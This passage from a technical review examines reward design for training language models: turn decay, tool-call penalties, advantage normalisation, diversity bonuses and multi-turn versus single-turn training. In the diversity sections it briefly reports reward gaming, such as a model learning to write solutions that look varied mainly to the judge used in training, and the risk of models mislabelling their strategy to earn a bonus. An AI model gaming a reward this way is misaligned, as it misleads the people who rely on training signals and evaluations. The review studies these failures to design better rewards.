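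A milder schedule therefore helps in mixed groups, but it helps less as the model improves. If 14 of the other 15 rollouts succeed on the first turn, a late success has to keep more than 93% of the full reward to score above the group's average. If all 15 do, any reduction puts the late success below average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for length penalties. In a group where every response is correct, the longest gets a negative advantage however small the penalty, because its reward is the lowest and so falls below the group's average.

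### What a learned value estimate changes

PPO is less prone to this problem because its value function lets it give a wrong first answer a negative advantage and the correct second answer a positive one, as in the earlier three-answer example.

PPO programs often normalise advantages too, but over a batch of many questions, so small differences between answers to one easy question can't be inflated in the same way. The protection depends on an accurate value function, and it doesn't help if the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 8,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was right. With PPO, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 53.4% to 43.6%, and the number of AIME 2024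 problems solved fell from 17 of 30 to 7. With GRPO, average accuracy fell only to 51.0%.

Adding the rewards together in a similar way caused no such harm on simpler tool-use tasks, where PPO cut tool calls from 1.40 to 0.37 per question and accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. This model often needs more than 8,000 tokens for competition problems, so the two rewards conflict much more on those problems.

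### Multiplying or subtracting

A penalty that applies to failures as well as successes can reward a model for giving up. Suppose each tool call subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and four rollouts fail after 0, 3, 3 and 3 calls. The one that made no calls gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the penalty multiplies the reward instead, all four get zero reward and the group has no effect on training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues that penalties on the length of wrong answers push a model, over thousands of updates, to shorten its reasoning until little is left.

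When an answer is either right or wrong, multiplying the reward has the same effect as subtracting only from successes. Multiplying by 0.8 turns 1 into 0.8 and leaves 0 unchanged. The two methods differ when answers can earn partial credit. Multiplying by 0.8 then takes 0.1 from an answer worth 0.5 and 0.2 from a full success, so the pressure to be brief grows with quality. Subtracting only above a certain quality requires choosing a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several thresholds when training chat models, and every one did worse than ordinary GRPO.

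At every strength tested, a subtractive penalty quickly shortened the responses and severely reduced performance, while a multiplicative one let performance keep improving. With the multiplicative penalty, a 7B model scored 46.9% on AIME 2025 using 8,582 tokens per response, compared with 44.7% and 12,540 tokens for GRPO.

Exponential and linear turn decay are both multiplicative, which doesn't prevent sign reversal, as the example at the start shows. Li, Lou and colleagues deal with reversal separately, by discarding groups in which every response earns the maximum and choosing the strongest penalty that still gives a top-scoring response of average length a non-negative advantage in nearly every remaining group. *APR* (2026) also recommends discarding all-correct groups, which DAPO does by default. But this filtering removes from training the problems a model always solves, which are often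 the ones where it could most safely use fewer turns.

### Limiting the efficiency advantage

Another approach computes the advantage for correctness first and then adjusts it by a limited amount. Lin and Xu (2025) adopted this approach in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* after a failed attempt to make Qwen3-8B run code earlier in its solutions. They had added a bonus for early code to the reward of correct answers. When every answer in a group was correct, normalisation gave roughly half of them a negative advantage just for running code later than average, and training collapsed.

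They then left the reward unchanged and added the incentive to the advantage, limiting it to 70% or 90% of the advantage for correctness. In a group with both correct and incorrect answers, a correct answer therefore keeps at least 10% of its positive advantage. In an all-correct group, the advantage for correctness is zero, so the limit and the incentive are zero too. Training was stable, and the first code call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, with no clear change in accuracy on AIME 2025.

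Fang and Sun's method, AdaTIR, uses a similar limit to reduce tool calls. It penalises only correct rollouts, and only on easy problems, meaning those where more than 20% of rollouts succeed. With 16 rollouts, four successes are enough, so the penalty applies to many problems that the model usually gets wrong. The penalty rises with the number of calls along a sine curve, so the first call adds the most to it.

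AdaTIR normalises correctness and efficiency separately within each group. The advantage of a correct rollout is

A = A_acc + β · clip(A_eff, −δ|A_acc| − η, δ|A_acc| + η)

where A_acc is the advantage for correctness and A_eff the advantage for efficiency. Fang and Sun set β to 0.9, δ to 0.99 and η to 0.0001. In the worst case, the result is

(1 − βδ) · A_acc − βη = 0.109 · A_acc − 0.00009

which is positive if A_acc is above about 0.0008. In a group of 16 with at least one failure, A_acc for a correct rollout is never below 0.26, so a correct answer in a mixed group can't end up with a negative advantage.

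The small margin η weakens the guarantee when all rollouts are correct. A_acc is then zero, and a rollout with more calls than average can get an advantage as low as −0.00009. That is about 19,000 times smaller than the −1.73 in the opening example, too small to matter unless the training program normalises the advantages again. With advantages this small, all-correct groups also barely train the model to make fewer calls, so AdaTIR's reduction in calls must come almost entirely from problems on which some rollouts fail.

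The table compares AdaTIR with ordinary GRPO on a 7B model, averaged over 16 answers per problem.

| Test | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, AdaTIR | Calls, GRPO | Calls, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

Accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by about two points, as it did for a 3B model. When Fang and Sun blocked all tool use, AdaTIR still beat GRPO by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so the model seems to have learned to do more of the work itself. But it sometimes fails to use a tool when it needs one, which caused 92% of AdaTIR's errors on the GSM8K problems that GRPO got right.

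To test the limit on its own, Fang and Sun trained a 1.5B model with the same penalty placed directly in the reward. Its gradients exploded near step 1,100 and training collapsed, while the run with the limit stayed stable. The model trained with the limit solved 18 of the 60 problems on the two AIME exams, compared with 15 for the model with the penalty in the reward and 16 for GRPO. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion about accuracy, so the collapse is stronger evidence for the limit, though it comes from a single run.

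Yuan and colleagues replace the hard limit with a smooth one. When the correctness and efficiency advantages conflict, they multiply the correctness advantage by a factor between 0 and 1, which can shrink it but never change its sign. In their mathematics experiment, this raised average accuracy from the original model's 53.4% to 56.6% with PPO and 59.9% with GRPO. But if every rollout is correct, the correctness advantage is zero and their formula returns the full efficiency advantage. They then normalise the result, so the −1.73 comes back under GRPO.

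*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids negative values by comparing correct answers only with one another. Each correct answer gets a weight proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is its reward for brevity, and the weights average 1. If r is the exponential turn reward and λ is 0.5, the three quick successes in the opening example each get a weight of 1.11 and the slower one gets 0.67. Training still reinforces the slower success, but less than the quick ones. On a 7B model, DRPO cut response length from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and accuracy fell by 2.6%.

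### How a model drifts to making no calls

None of these limits stops a model from gradually abandoning its tools if the efficiency target keeps falling. OTC-PO, the tool-call reward described earlier, takes its target from the fewest calls in any correct rollout. With a limit of four calls, a correct answer after three calls earns 1 while the target is three, but only 0.59 on the same question once the target has fallen to zero.

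Each time the target falls, the reward favours shorter rollouts more strongly. The model then produces more of them and is more likely to find an even shorter success, which lowers the target again. A lucky guess made without any calls can lower it to zero. If the program stores the lowest count for each question, the target can never rise again. If it uses only the current group, the target can in principle recover, but only while some rollouts still make calls. Once none do, GRPO has no examples of a call helping, so it can't teach the model to make calls again.

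In *CARE-PO* (November 2026), Ye, Yao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 27B model with OTC-PO. After step 300, tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout. In a longer, 1,000-step run, the model again stopped calling tools, and its success rate in training also fell. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse in the same way.

Length targets taken from a model's own best results have also done badly. Li, Chen and colleagues tested HAPO, which compares each response with the shortest correct one so far for the same question. It was the least accurate of the four methods they trained, at all three model sizes. On the 7B model it scored 59.6% with 1,717 tokens per response, while DRPO scored 71.4% with 1,502. The two methods also differ in other ways, so HAPO's target may not explain the whole gap.

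A penalty with no target can also suppress tool use. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a plain tool penalty lowered the average score to 46.0, from 51.9 with GRPO.

### A budget fixed before training

CARE-PO gives each training task a fixed call budget. To set it, Ye and colleagues use a language model to reduce a recorded successful attempt to the steps that were needed. A second check confirms that the result is achievable. The number of steps becomes the budget, and the facts found along the way become a checklist of evidence. The 300 training tasks have budgets of three to five calls, while the recorded attempts used seven to twelve.

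The reward is the value of the result multiplied by an efficiency factor:

R = V · [1 + λ · tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is 1 if the answer is correct; otherwise, it is b times the share of the checklist the model found. The penalty u is the number of calls divided by the budget, counting repeated calls twice, plus the share of the checklist the model never found. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5 when λ = 0.5.

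This bound allows a guarantee about ranking. A failure can earn at most b(1 + λ), and a success always earns at least 1 − λ. No failure can therefore outrank a success if

b < (1 − λ) / (1 + λ)

which is one-third when λ is 0.5. Ye and colleagues set b no higher than 0.30, so the best possible failure earns 0.45 and the worst success 0.5.

The prompt can also include a low-effort or high-effort tag, and the penalty for a call is 2.25 times as large under the low tag as under the high one. The table shows rewards under the high tag (γ = 0.67, b = 0.30) for a task with a budget of four.

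| Outcome | Calls | Evidence found | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | all | 1.16 |
| Correct | 4 | all | 1.00 |
| Correct | 6, two of them repeats | all | 0.71 |
| Correct | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 2 | all | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 4 | half | 0.13 |
| Wrong | 0 | none | 0 |

A lucky guess made without any calls gets no more reward than a correct answer that used the whole call budget, because the penalty for missing evidence is as large as the penalty avoided by making no calls.

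CARE-PO still normalises rewards as GRPO does, so it guarantees the ranking of rollouts but not the sign of their advantages. If three correct rollouts used two calls each and another correct one used four, the first three would again get +0.58 each and the last −1.73. Ye and colleagues partly offset this by adding the recorded attempt to every group. If that attempt used ten calls without repeats, it would earn 0.55, which would lower the group's average reward and raise the four-call rollout's advantage from −1.73 to −0.03. They also never let the recorded attempt's own advantage fall below zero, so training doesn't discourage it.

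The recorded attempt matters most when every rollout in the group fails. If eight rollouts all give wrong answers without calling a tool, ordinary GRPO gives the model no learning signal. With the recorded attempt in the group, each of the eight gets an advantage of −0.35 and the attempt gets +2.83, which pushes the model back towards using its tools. In the 1,000-step run on the 27B model, CARE-PO settled at about three tool calls per rollout, and fewer than 1% of rollouts made none.

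Ye and colleagues didn't remove the fixed budget or the recorded attempt separately, so it is unclear which of them prevents the collapse. They did remove the penalty for missing evidence from the 9B model's reward. The model's calls then rose from 3.42 to 4.00 per question, mostly in episodes that ended in a wrong answer, and its success rate barely changed. We can't tell from this experiment whether this penalty prevents collapse, because the 9B model hadn't collapsed under OTC-PO either.

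The next table gives results on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools. "Before" is the model without any of this training, so the gains in success may come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

| Model | Success before | Success, low tag | Success, high tag | Calls before | Calls, low tag | Calls, high tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 8.27 | 5.01 | 7.60 |
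| 9B | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.8% | 8.26 | 3.42 | 4.44 |
| 27B | 51.3% | 57.4% | 54.7% | 10.66 | 5.20 | 6.12 |

In a sample of attempts by the untrained 9B and 27B models, 83% contained at least one call that the model could have dropped or merged with another.

The 9B model's success rate fell under both tags on four tests whose questions combine several facts, usually two. On 2WikiMultihopQA it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% under the low tag and 70.4% under the high one, while OTC-PO, with its moving target, scored 70.6%. Ye and colleagues point out that such questions leave few unnecessary calls to remove, and that the 9B model cut its calls the most. Under the low tag it made 23% as many calls as before, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model.

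The shape of the reward may contribute. CARE-PO's efficiency factor keeps rising as the number of calls falls below the budget, so a model always gains by finding the same evidence in fewer calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues also fix their budget in advance, but they don't penalise calls within it, so the penalty gives the model no incentive to use fewer.

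## Do the models try new strategies, or only new answers?

Liu and colleagues added the repetition penalty to get a model to try another strategy after a failure, but the penalty depends only on whether the final answer is new. They interpreted the rise in effective answers from 80% to over 90% during training as a sign that the model had learned to explore and reflect.

But they have no run without the penalty to compare with, and better first-turn accuracy alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose half of all episodes end with a correct first answer, which always counts as effective, and 60% of the answers in the other episodes are effective. The average share of effective answers per episode is then 80%. If the model learns to solve 75% of problems on the first turn and nothing else changes, the average rises to 90%.

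Even a real drop in repetition would only show that the models gave new answers, not that they tried new strategies. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, illustrate what counts as a different strategy with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The quadratic formula and the factorisation (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 are different strategies, but two uses of the formula that differ in how many steps they show are the same strategy. Suppose a model uses the formula, makes a sign error and answers −2 and −3. If it then repeats the calculation correctly, it gets a new answer from the old strategy. If it instead factorises, makes a similar error and gets −2 and −3 again, the penalty treats the attempt as a repeat even though the strategy is new.

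### What changed in the reasoning

Before any reinforcement learning, the model gave four different answers to the alphabet puzzle in five turns, but its reasoning barely changed. On every turn, it wrote that it needed to work out the values of the letters in "numeric", but it never did. It guessed the correct answer, 1, on the fourth turn, then repeated the same working word for word on the fifth and answered −1.

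Liu and colleagues also give an example of a problem the model solved after multi-turn training. The problem asks for the sum of all positive whole numbers n for which (n + 18)/n is a whole number. On the first turn, the model rewrote the fraction as 1 + 18/n and worked out that n must divide 18, but it listed only 1 and 18. On the second, it listed all six divisors but did not add them. On the third, it added them and got 39. The model gave three different answers using the same method. Keeping the method was right here because it was sound and the model only had to finish applying it.

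The matrix episode described earlier comes closer to a change of strategy, since the model dropped its objection to the question and tried reading 17 as a determinant. But a few selected episodes can't show how often this happens, and none of them shows the multi-turn model attempting the alphabet puzzle. In their summary of these cases, Liu and colleagues rate exploration as high before reinforcement learning (the episode with the guesses), absent after single-turn training and moderate after multi-turn training.

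### How far elimination alone can go

The earlier four-option example extends to any multiple-choice question. A model that picks at random from m options and never repeats itself succeeds within k turns with probability k/m, up to a maximum of 1. If it may repeat itself, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. Over five turns, this gives:

| | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, repeats allowed | 76% | 41% |
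| Random guesses, no repeats | 100%, by turn four | 50% |

Three of the tests that Liu and colleagues use are normally multiple-choice. GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (57 academic subjects) have four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten. Elimination is this easy only if the prompt lists the options, and they don't say whether it did. The prompts they print are for mathematics and for TheoremQA, a set of questions about theorems. These are the five-turn success rates they report for the 3B model:

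| | GPQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 75.2% | 42.2% |
| Single-turn training | 50.1% | 66.8% | 48.3% |
| Five-turn training | 52.3% | 85.2% | 60.9% |

If the prompts did list the options, the model still repeated itself often. A model that fails a four-option question five times can name at most three different options, so at least two of its turns must be repeats or unusable answers. After five-turn training, this would have happened on 48% of GPQA questions and 15% of MMLU questions. At most 81% of the model's GPQA answers could then have been effective, and its GPQA score would be well below the 76% expected from random guessing. The habit of changing answers, which the model learned on mathematics, would have carried over only in part.

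The model probably saw the answer options, because 52.3% would be a surprisingly high score for a three-billion-parameter model answering graduate-level science questions in its own words. If the prompts left the options out, elimination explains much less.

On MMLU-Pro, blind elimination could account for the whole score. Suppose the model gets 30% of ten-option questions right on the first turn, then tries four of the other nine options at random on the questions it missed. It would solve 0.30 + 0.70 × 4/9 = 61%, almost exactly the reported figure. A model with the same first-turn accuracy that repeated itself more, and tried only about 2.35 other options on average, would score 48%, the figure after single-turn training. Liu and colleagues report only the five-turn rates, not the first-turn accuracy that would show how much the later turns contributed.

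### Counting approaches instead of answers

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair. The two judges agreed on 80% of the pairs, and Lee and colleagues settled the rest.

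Their automatic judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. It differed from those labels on only two of the 64 pairs where the two people agreed, but on ten of the 16 where they disagreed, so it is reliable for clear cases but no better than chance for hard ones.

Simpler measures of similarity do badly even on clear cases. Lee and colleagues made small changes to solutions, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Two solutions with the same approach were then rated less similar than two with different approaches, both when comparing overlapping word pairs and when comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

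They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards for variety. The table shows accuracy on olympiad problems and, on a separate set of problems, the average number of approaches that GPT-5.2 found among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.79 |
| Reward for different embeddings | 26.5% | 1.85 |
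| Reward for different wording | 28.2% | 1.52 |
| Reward for different equations | 29.3% | 1.88 |
| Reward for different approaches, according to a judge | 29.7% | 1.43 |

Every kind of training reduced the number of approaches the models used. On a 7B model, rewards for different embeddings, wording and equations each led to fewer approaches than ordinary GRPO. The reward for different wording made the wording more varied, but about 81% of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

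The last row is the most discouraging because its reward targets approaches directly. During training, a different judge, Qwen3.5-35B, grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution earned 1/√n, where n was the size of its group. The number of approaches fell from the untrained model's level by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, so the model had learned to write solutions that looked different mainly to the judge used in training.

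Lee and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of samples, sets covering more approaches gave better results, both when one correct sample was enough and when the answer was chosen by a vote across the samples. In a further experiment, training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

A judge's diversity score also depends on the scale it uses. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) has GPT-5.4 rate 32 solutions from 0 to 10 on differences in reasoning flow, formulas and overall approach, and averages the three ratings. Step order counts towards the reasoning flow rating, so solutions that take the same steps in a different order could score as diverse.

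Hu and colleagues report better results from a judge-based reward. Their judge groups the rollouts for a problem by strategy, and the program divides each rollout's GRPO advantage by f^α, where f is the size of its group and α is between 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, the average of Pass@k for k up to 64 was 16.0% with this method and 11.6% with ordinary GRPO. Pass@k depends only on correct answers, so a model can't raise it by fooling the judge.

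Their formula has an odd side effect, because it also divides the negative advantages. Suppose six of eight rollouts use the quadratic formula, five of them correctly. One factorises correctly, and one draws a graph and gets the wrong answer. With α = 1, the advantages are:

| Rollout | GRPO | Divided by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Formula, wrong | −1.73 | −0.29 |
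| Factorisation, correct | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Graph, wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 |

A failure with a rare strategy is penalised six times as heavily as a failure with the common one. The model should try something new after a wrong answer, and this penalty discourages it from doing so. Not dividing negative advantages would remove the difference.

### When a program can check the strategy

A model's strategy is easier to verify when its output is a program. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on optimisation problems such as planning delivery routes. The model declares one of three strategies, then writes code for it. It can translate the problem into equations for a commercial solver, write an exact algorithm suited to the problem, or use a heuristic search that looks for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one.

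A correct program earns 5 points for format, execution and the right result, plus a bonus of up to 1 for being unusual. Wrong programs get no bonus. The strategy part of the bonus is 0.7 × (−log p / log N), where N is the number of correct programs for the problem and p is the share of them that use the same strategy. If seven of eight correct programs use the solver and one uses heuristic search, the heuristic program gets 0.70 and each of the others gets 0.045. The rest of the bonus rewards running times that are unusual among programs using the same strategy.

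A model could cheat by attaching a rare label to an ordinary program, so Zhang and colleagues check the label against the code. A program labelled as using the solver must call it, and programs labelled as exact algorithms or heuristic search must not. The difference between those last two labels is easier to fake, because keywords in the model's explanation count as evidence for either.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks for a 4B model.

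| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.6% | 58.5% |
| With bonus for unusual running times | 44.4% | 59.0% |
| With bonus for unusual strategies | 44.0% | 61.5% |
| With both | 45.6% | 62.3% |

The strategy bonus mainly improves Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts works. Zhang and colleagues tried six weights for the bonus, and Pass@8 was between 60.9% and 62.3% at all of them, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in Pass@1 are less convincing because they followed no clear pattern as the weight changed.

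A model trained to use only the solver reached 69.9% on Pass@8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.5% for the model that could choose. Before training, offering the choice had lowered Pass@1 from 50.7% to 43.3%, so the model had to learn to choose well. These results are the best evidence here that rewarding strategies can work. But the prompt listed all three strategies, and a model retrying a mathematics problem has no such list. The attempts were also independent, and a program could check much of what the model declared.

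Research ideas are at the other extreme, with no fixed list of strategies. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose ways to improve the training of other models, and rewarded each idea based on the results of running it. On one of their two tasks, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the first 128 proposals and 119 of 128 by the end.

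On the other task, they tried penalising ideas that shared words with the previous round's. The overlap stayed level, but the results were "not markedly better" than without the penalty. This is weak evidence against rewarding variety, because they stopped the run early. The penalty also measured only shared words, so the model could have avoided it by rewording an old idea.

In the same project, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed a training method that gave responses, whether right or wrong, a bonus of up to 0.15 for sharing few words with others in their group. A model trained this way scored 19.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 48.0% for the baseline. A model trained with another proposal, which used the same learning rate and type of loss, scored 65.6%, so those settings alone don't explain the drop.

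### Variety from uncertainty instead of a bonus

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues against bonuses for variety altogether, mainly because a bonus can favour a less accurate model over a more accurate one. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores a set of responses by multiplying its average reward by the diversity of its strategies. If diversity is simply the number of strategies, four correct responses that share one strategy score 1 × 1 = 1, while three correct responses and a wrong one that uses a second strategy score 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

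Orney and colleagues aim to credit promising strategies before they first succeed, and they report Pass@k gains of up to 20% on mathematics tests. So the objection holds for the formula, but it doesn't show that the method fails in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues think a model should vary its responses because it is uncertain which one will earn the reward. Their objective, ROSA, uses several possible reward functions. It draws n responses, takes the best reward among them under each function, and averages over the functions:

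J = average over R of max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) )

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one giving a reward of 1 for answer A and the other giving 1 for answer B. With two draws, a model that always answers A scores 0.5. A model that gives each answer half the time has a 1 − 0.5² = 75% chance of including the rewarded answer, so it scores 0.75. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both models 0.5. If the function that rewards A is 80% likely, the best model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. It never gives a third answer that neither function rewards, whereas an entropy bonus would keep some probability on that answer.

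The argument concerns single responses, but it also applies to retries. If a model is unsure whether the answer is 53 or 47 and the user rejects 53, repeating 53 gains nothing, so a plain reward for success within five turns already favours a new answer without a repetition penalty. But when every rollout fails, that reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The repetition penalty provides a training signal in that case, which the model's uncertainty alone does not.

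ROSA also needs someone to supply the reward functions. When a question has one correct answer and one known reward, the best model under ROSA gives that answer every time. In one mathematics experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used four functions, each rewarding correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. Getting four methods this way would take a reward function for each, and therefore a reliable way to tell methods apart, which Lee and colleagues had trouble getting from their judge.

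### Telling a new strategy from a new guess

Researchers can test this without a judge. After multi-turn training, they can ask the model each question repeatedly, without the history, and discard repeated answers until it has given five different ones. This procedure rules out old answers perfectly but gives the model no other information from its earlier attempts. If the model solves no more problems in a real five-turn conversation, there is no sign that it gains anything from its failures beyond ruling out old answers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers could also run the conversation with and without the options. A gain that comes from elimination should shrink when the options are removed.

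Researchers could tell a reasoned answer from a guess by hiding the final answer and asking a second model to derive it from the working. In the alphabet puzzle, the working was the same on the fourth and fifth turns, but one answer was 1 and the other was −1, so nobody could derive both from it.

A reasoned answer can still come from the old strategy, as it did with the divisors of 18. Detecting a new strategy requires a judge that was not used in training. The judge should group the attempts in each episode by approach, with the final answers hidden. The problems should allow several approaches that the model can carry out. Lee and colleagues have assembled 469 problems, each of which a small model solved correctly using at least three approaches. But their human labels cover only correct solutions, and a retrying model produces mostly failed ones, so the judge would need to be checked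 against new labels.

Researchers could train the same model with and without the repetition penalty and count how often each version changes its approach after a wrong answer. They should also compare how often the next answer is right when the model changes its approach and when it changes only its answer. This comparison has to be made between attempts at the same problem, because models may change approach mainly on the hardest problems.

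## Is training over several turns better than training on single attempts?

Turn decay and repetition penalties are useful only if training over several turns is worth the extra computation. A multi-turn episode can contain several responses, so it takes more computation than a single-turn episode. Liu and colleagues gave each model 25,600 training episodes, which meant 25,600 responses in single-turn training and up to 128,000 with five turns. For models that will be used over several turns, most of the evidence favours multi-turn training. The results for first attempts conflict, and in one study multi-turn training made first attempts worse.

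### Gains on nine datasets

Liu and colleagues report that five-turn training raised success on held-out mathematics problems by up to 14%. Because this figure compares the single-turn model's Pass@5 with the multi-turn model's Succ@5, some of the gain may come from feedback during the test rather than from the training. When both models had five turns with feedback, the multi-turn model's lead peaked at a little over 6% of the single-turn model's score.

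They also compared training over several turns with training on single attempts, using five models with one to seven billion parameters. All the models were trained on mathematics problems from the MMQ-Math collection. The table shows the average change in five-turn success across the models.

| Dataset | Subject | Average change, in points | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQ-Math | Mathematics | +8.4 | 5 of 5 |
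| TheoremQA | Mathematics | +7.5 | 5 of 5 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | +2.6 | 5 of 5 |
| GPQA | Science | +4.6 | 5 of 5 |
| MMLU-STEM | Science | +3.3 | 3 of 5 |
| HotpotQA | Factual questions | +1.9 | 4 of 5 |
| ConcurrentQA | Factual questions | +1.4 | 4 of 5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | +12.6 | 5 of 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | +4.9 | 3 of 5 |

Of the 45 scores, 39 rose, four stayed the same and two fell. Any single score is weak evidence. Most of the published percentages equal a whole number of problems out of 128, which suggests that many of the tests were small. Two equally good models can easily differ by several points on 128 problems. But chance is unlikely to explain so many gains across five models.

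The largest average gain is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where a model can do better just by not repeating an option. Some of the other gains only recover part of what single-turn training lost. On GPQA, the 7B model scored 62.5% before any reinforcement learning, 50.8% after single-turn training and 56.9% after multi-turn training. The pattern on MMLU-Pro was similar. The results also depend on the training problems. When the 3B model trained on HotpotQA instead of mathematics, multi-turn training raised five of the nine scores and lowered three, including GSM8K, which fell from 89.1% to 85.0%.

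Liu and colleagues report in the main text that multi-turn training helps even when the model has only one turn, based on the best checkpoint from each training run. But their appendix plots every checkpoint, and there all the methods do about equally well at one turn and differ more as the number of turns grows. The appendix is more reliable, because picking the best of many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance.

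The feedback message itself seems to help. Five-turn training with "try again" messages reached a peak success rate over 8% higher than five-turn training with blank messages instead. Training with the messages also helped when they were absent at test time. Their exact wording made little difference.

### The same test for both kinds of training

In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch between Pass@5 and Succ@5 by giving every model five turns with feedback. They trained two models on mathematics problems from the same source as Liu and colleagues. The table shows average success on three mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests (GPQA and versions of MMLU).

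| Model and tests | Before training | Single-turn PPO | Liu and colleagues' method | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 34.8% | 44.6% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.3% | 37.5% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 63.8% | 65.7% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

Liu and colleagues' method beat single-turn training by 2 to 4 points on mathematics and by 7 to 14 points on the multiple-choice tests. Mu and colleagues observed models, particularly the Llama model, guessing by elimination on the multiple-choice tests, so the mathematics results are the better estimate of what multi-turn training adds on open-ended problems. Single-turn training mainly raised first-turn accuracy, and the resulting model could hardly correct an answer afterwards.

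DRIFT, their own method, reached similar scores with much less computation. It samples episodes once, from the untrained model, and scores each with turn decay and a repetition penalty. The model then learns to imitate the last response of each episode, with a weight proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the episode's reward. They used β = 0.1, so an episode with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 0.

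This kind of imitation can strengthen only behaviour that already appears in the untrained model's episodes. DRIFT did about as well as reinforcement learning, so the untrained models could probably already recover from a wrong answer some of the time, and training made them do it more often.

### A study that found no gain

Liu, Song and colleagues, at Tencent, came to the opposite conclusion in October 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K and compared single-turn training with three forms of multi-turn training:

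| Version | Reward for a correct answer on turn n | Responses used in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward, all turns | 1 | All |
| Constant reward, last turn | 1 | Only the last |
| Turn decay, all turns | 1 / log₂(n + 1) | All |

The single-turn and multi-turn models did about equally well when allowed eight turns. The multi-turn models did worse on single attempts, and the gap was smallest for those trained with turn decay.

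The measure for single attempts was Pass@8 at a temperature of 0, which amounts to the accuracy of one attempt. This changes what the result means. Suppose, with invented figures, that the single-turn model solves 85% of problems on the first turn and 86% within eight turns, while the multi-turn model solves 80% and 86%. The multi-turn model would then have learned to use its retries, because it starts lower but catches up by fixing 30% of its first-turn failures, compared with 7% for the single-turn model.

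A constant reward could cause this loss on the first turn, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes first or later. The smaller loss with turn decay is the most direct evidence that decay protects first attempts. Turn decay may also explain why Liu and colleagues, whose reward included a steeper version of it, found no loss on the first turn.

The differences between methods are probably larger than noise. Single-turn training is the same under all three rewards, and two of these nominally identical runs differed by an average of only about two of the 1,319 test problems. But Liu, Song and colleagues compare the methods overall by accuracy averaged over the whole of training, which gives a lower score to a method that learns slowly even if it reaches the same final accuracy.

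The study also covers only one model and one easy dataset, GSM8K, and none of its rewards penalises repeated answers. GSM8K leaves little room for improvement, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments a 3B model with single-turn training already solved 93% of these problems within five turns. They too found much smaller gains on GSM8K than on their other two mathematics datasets, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

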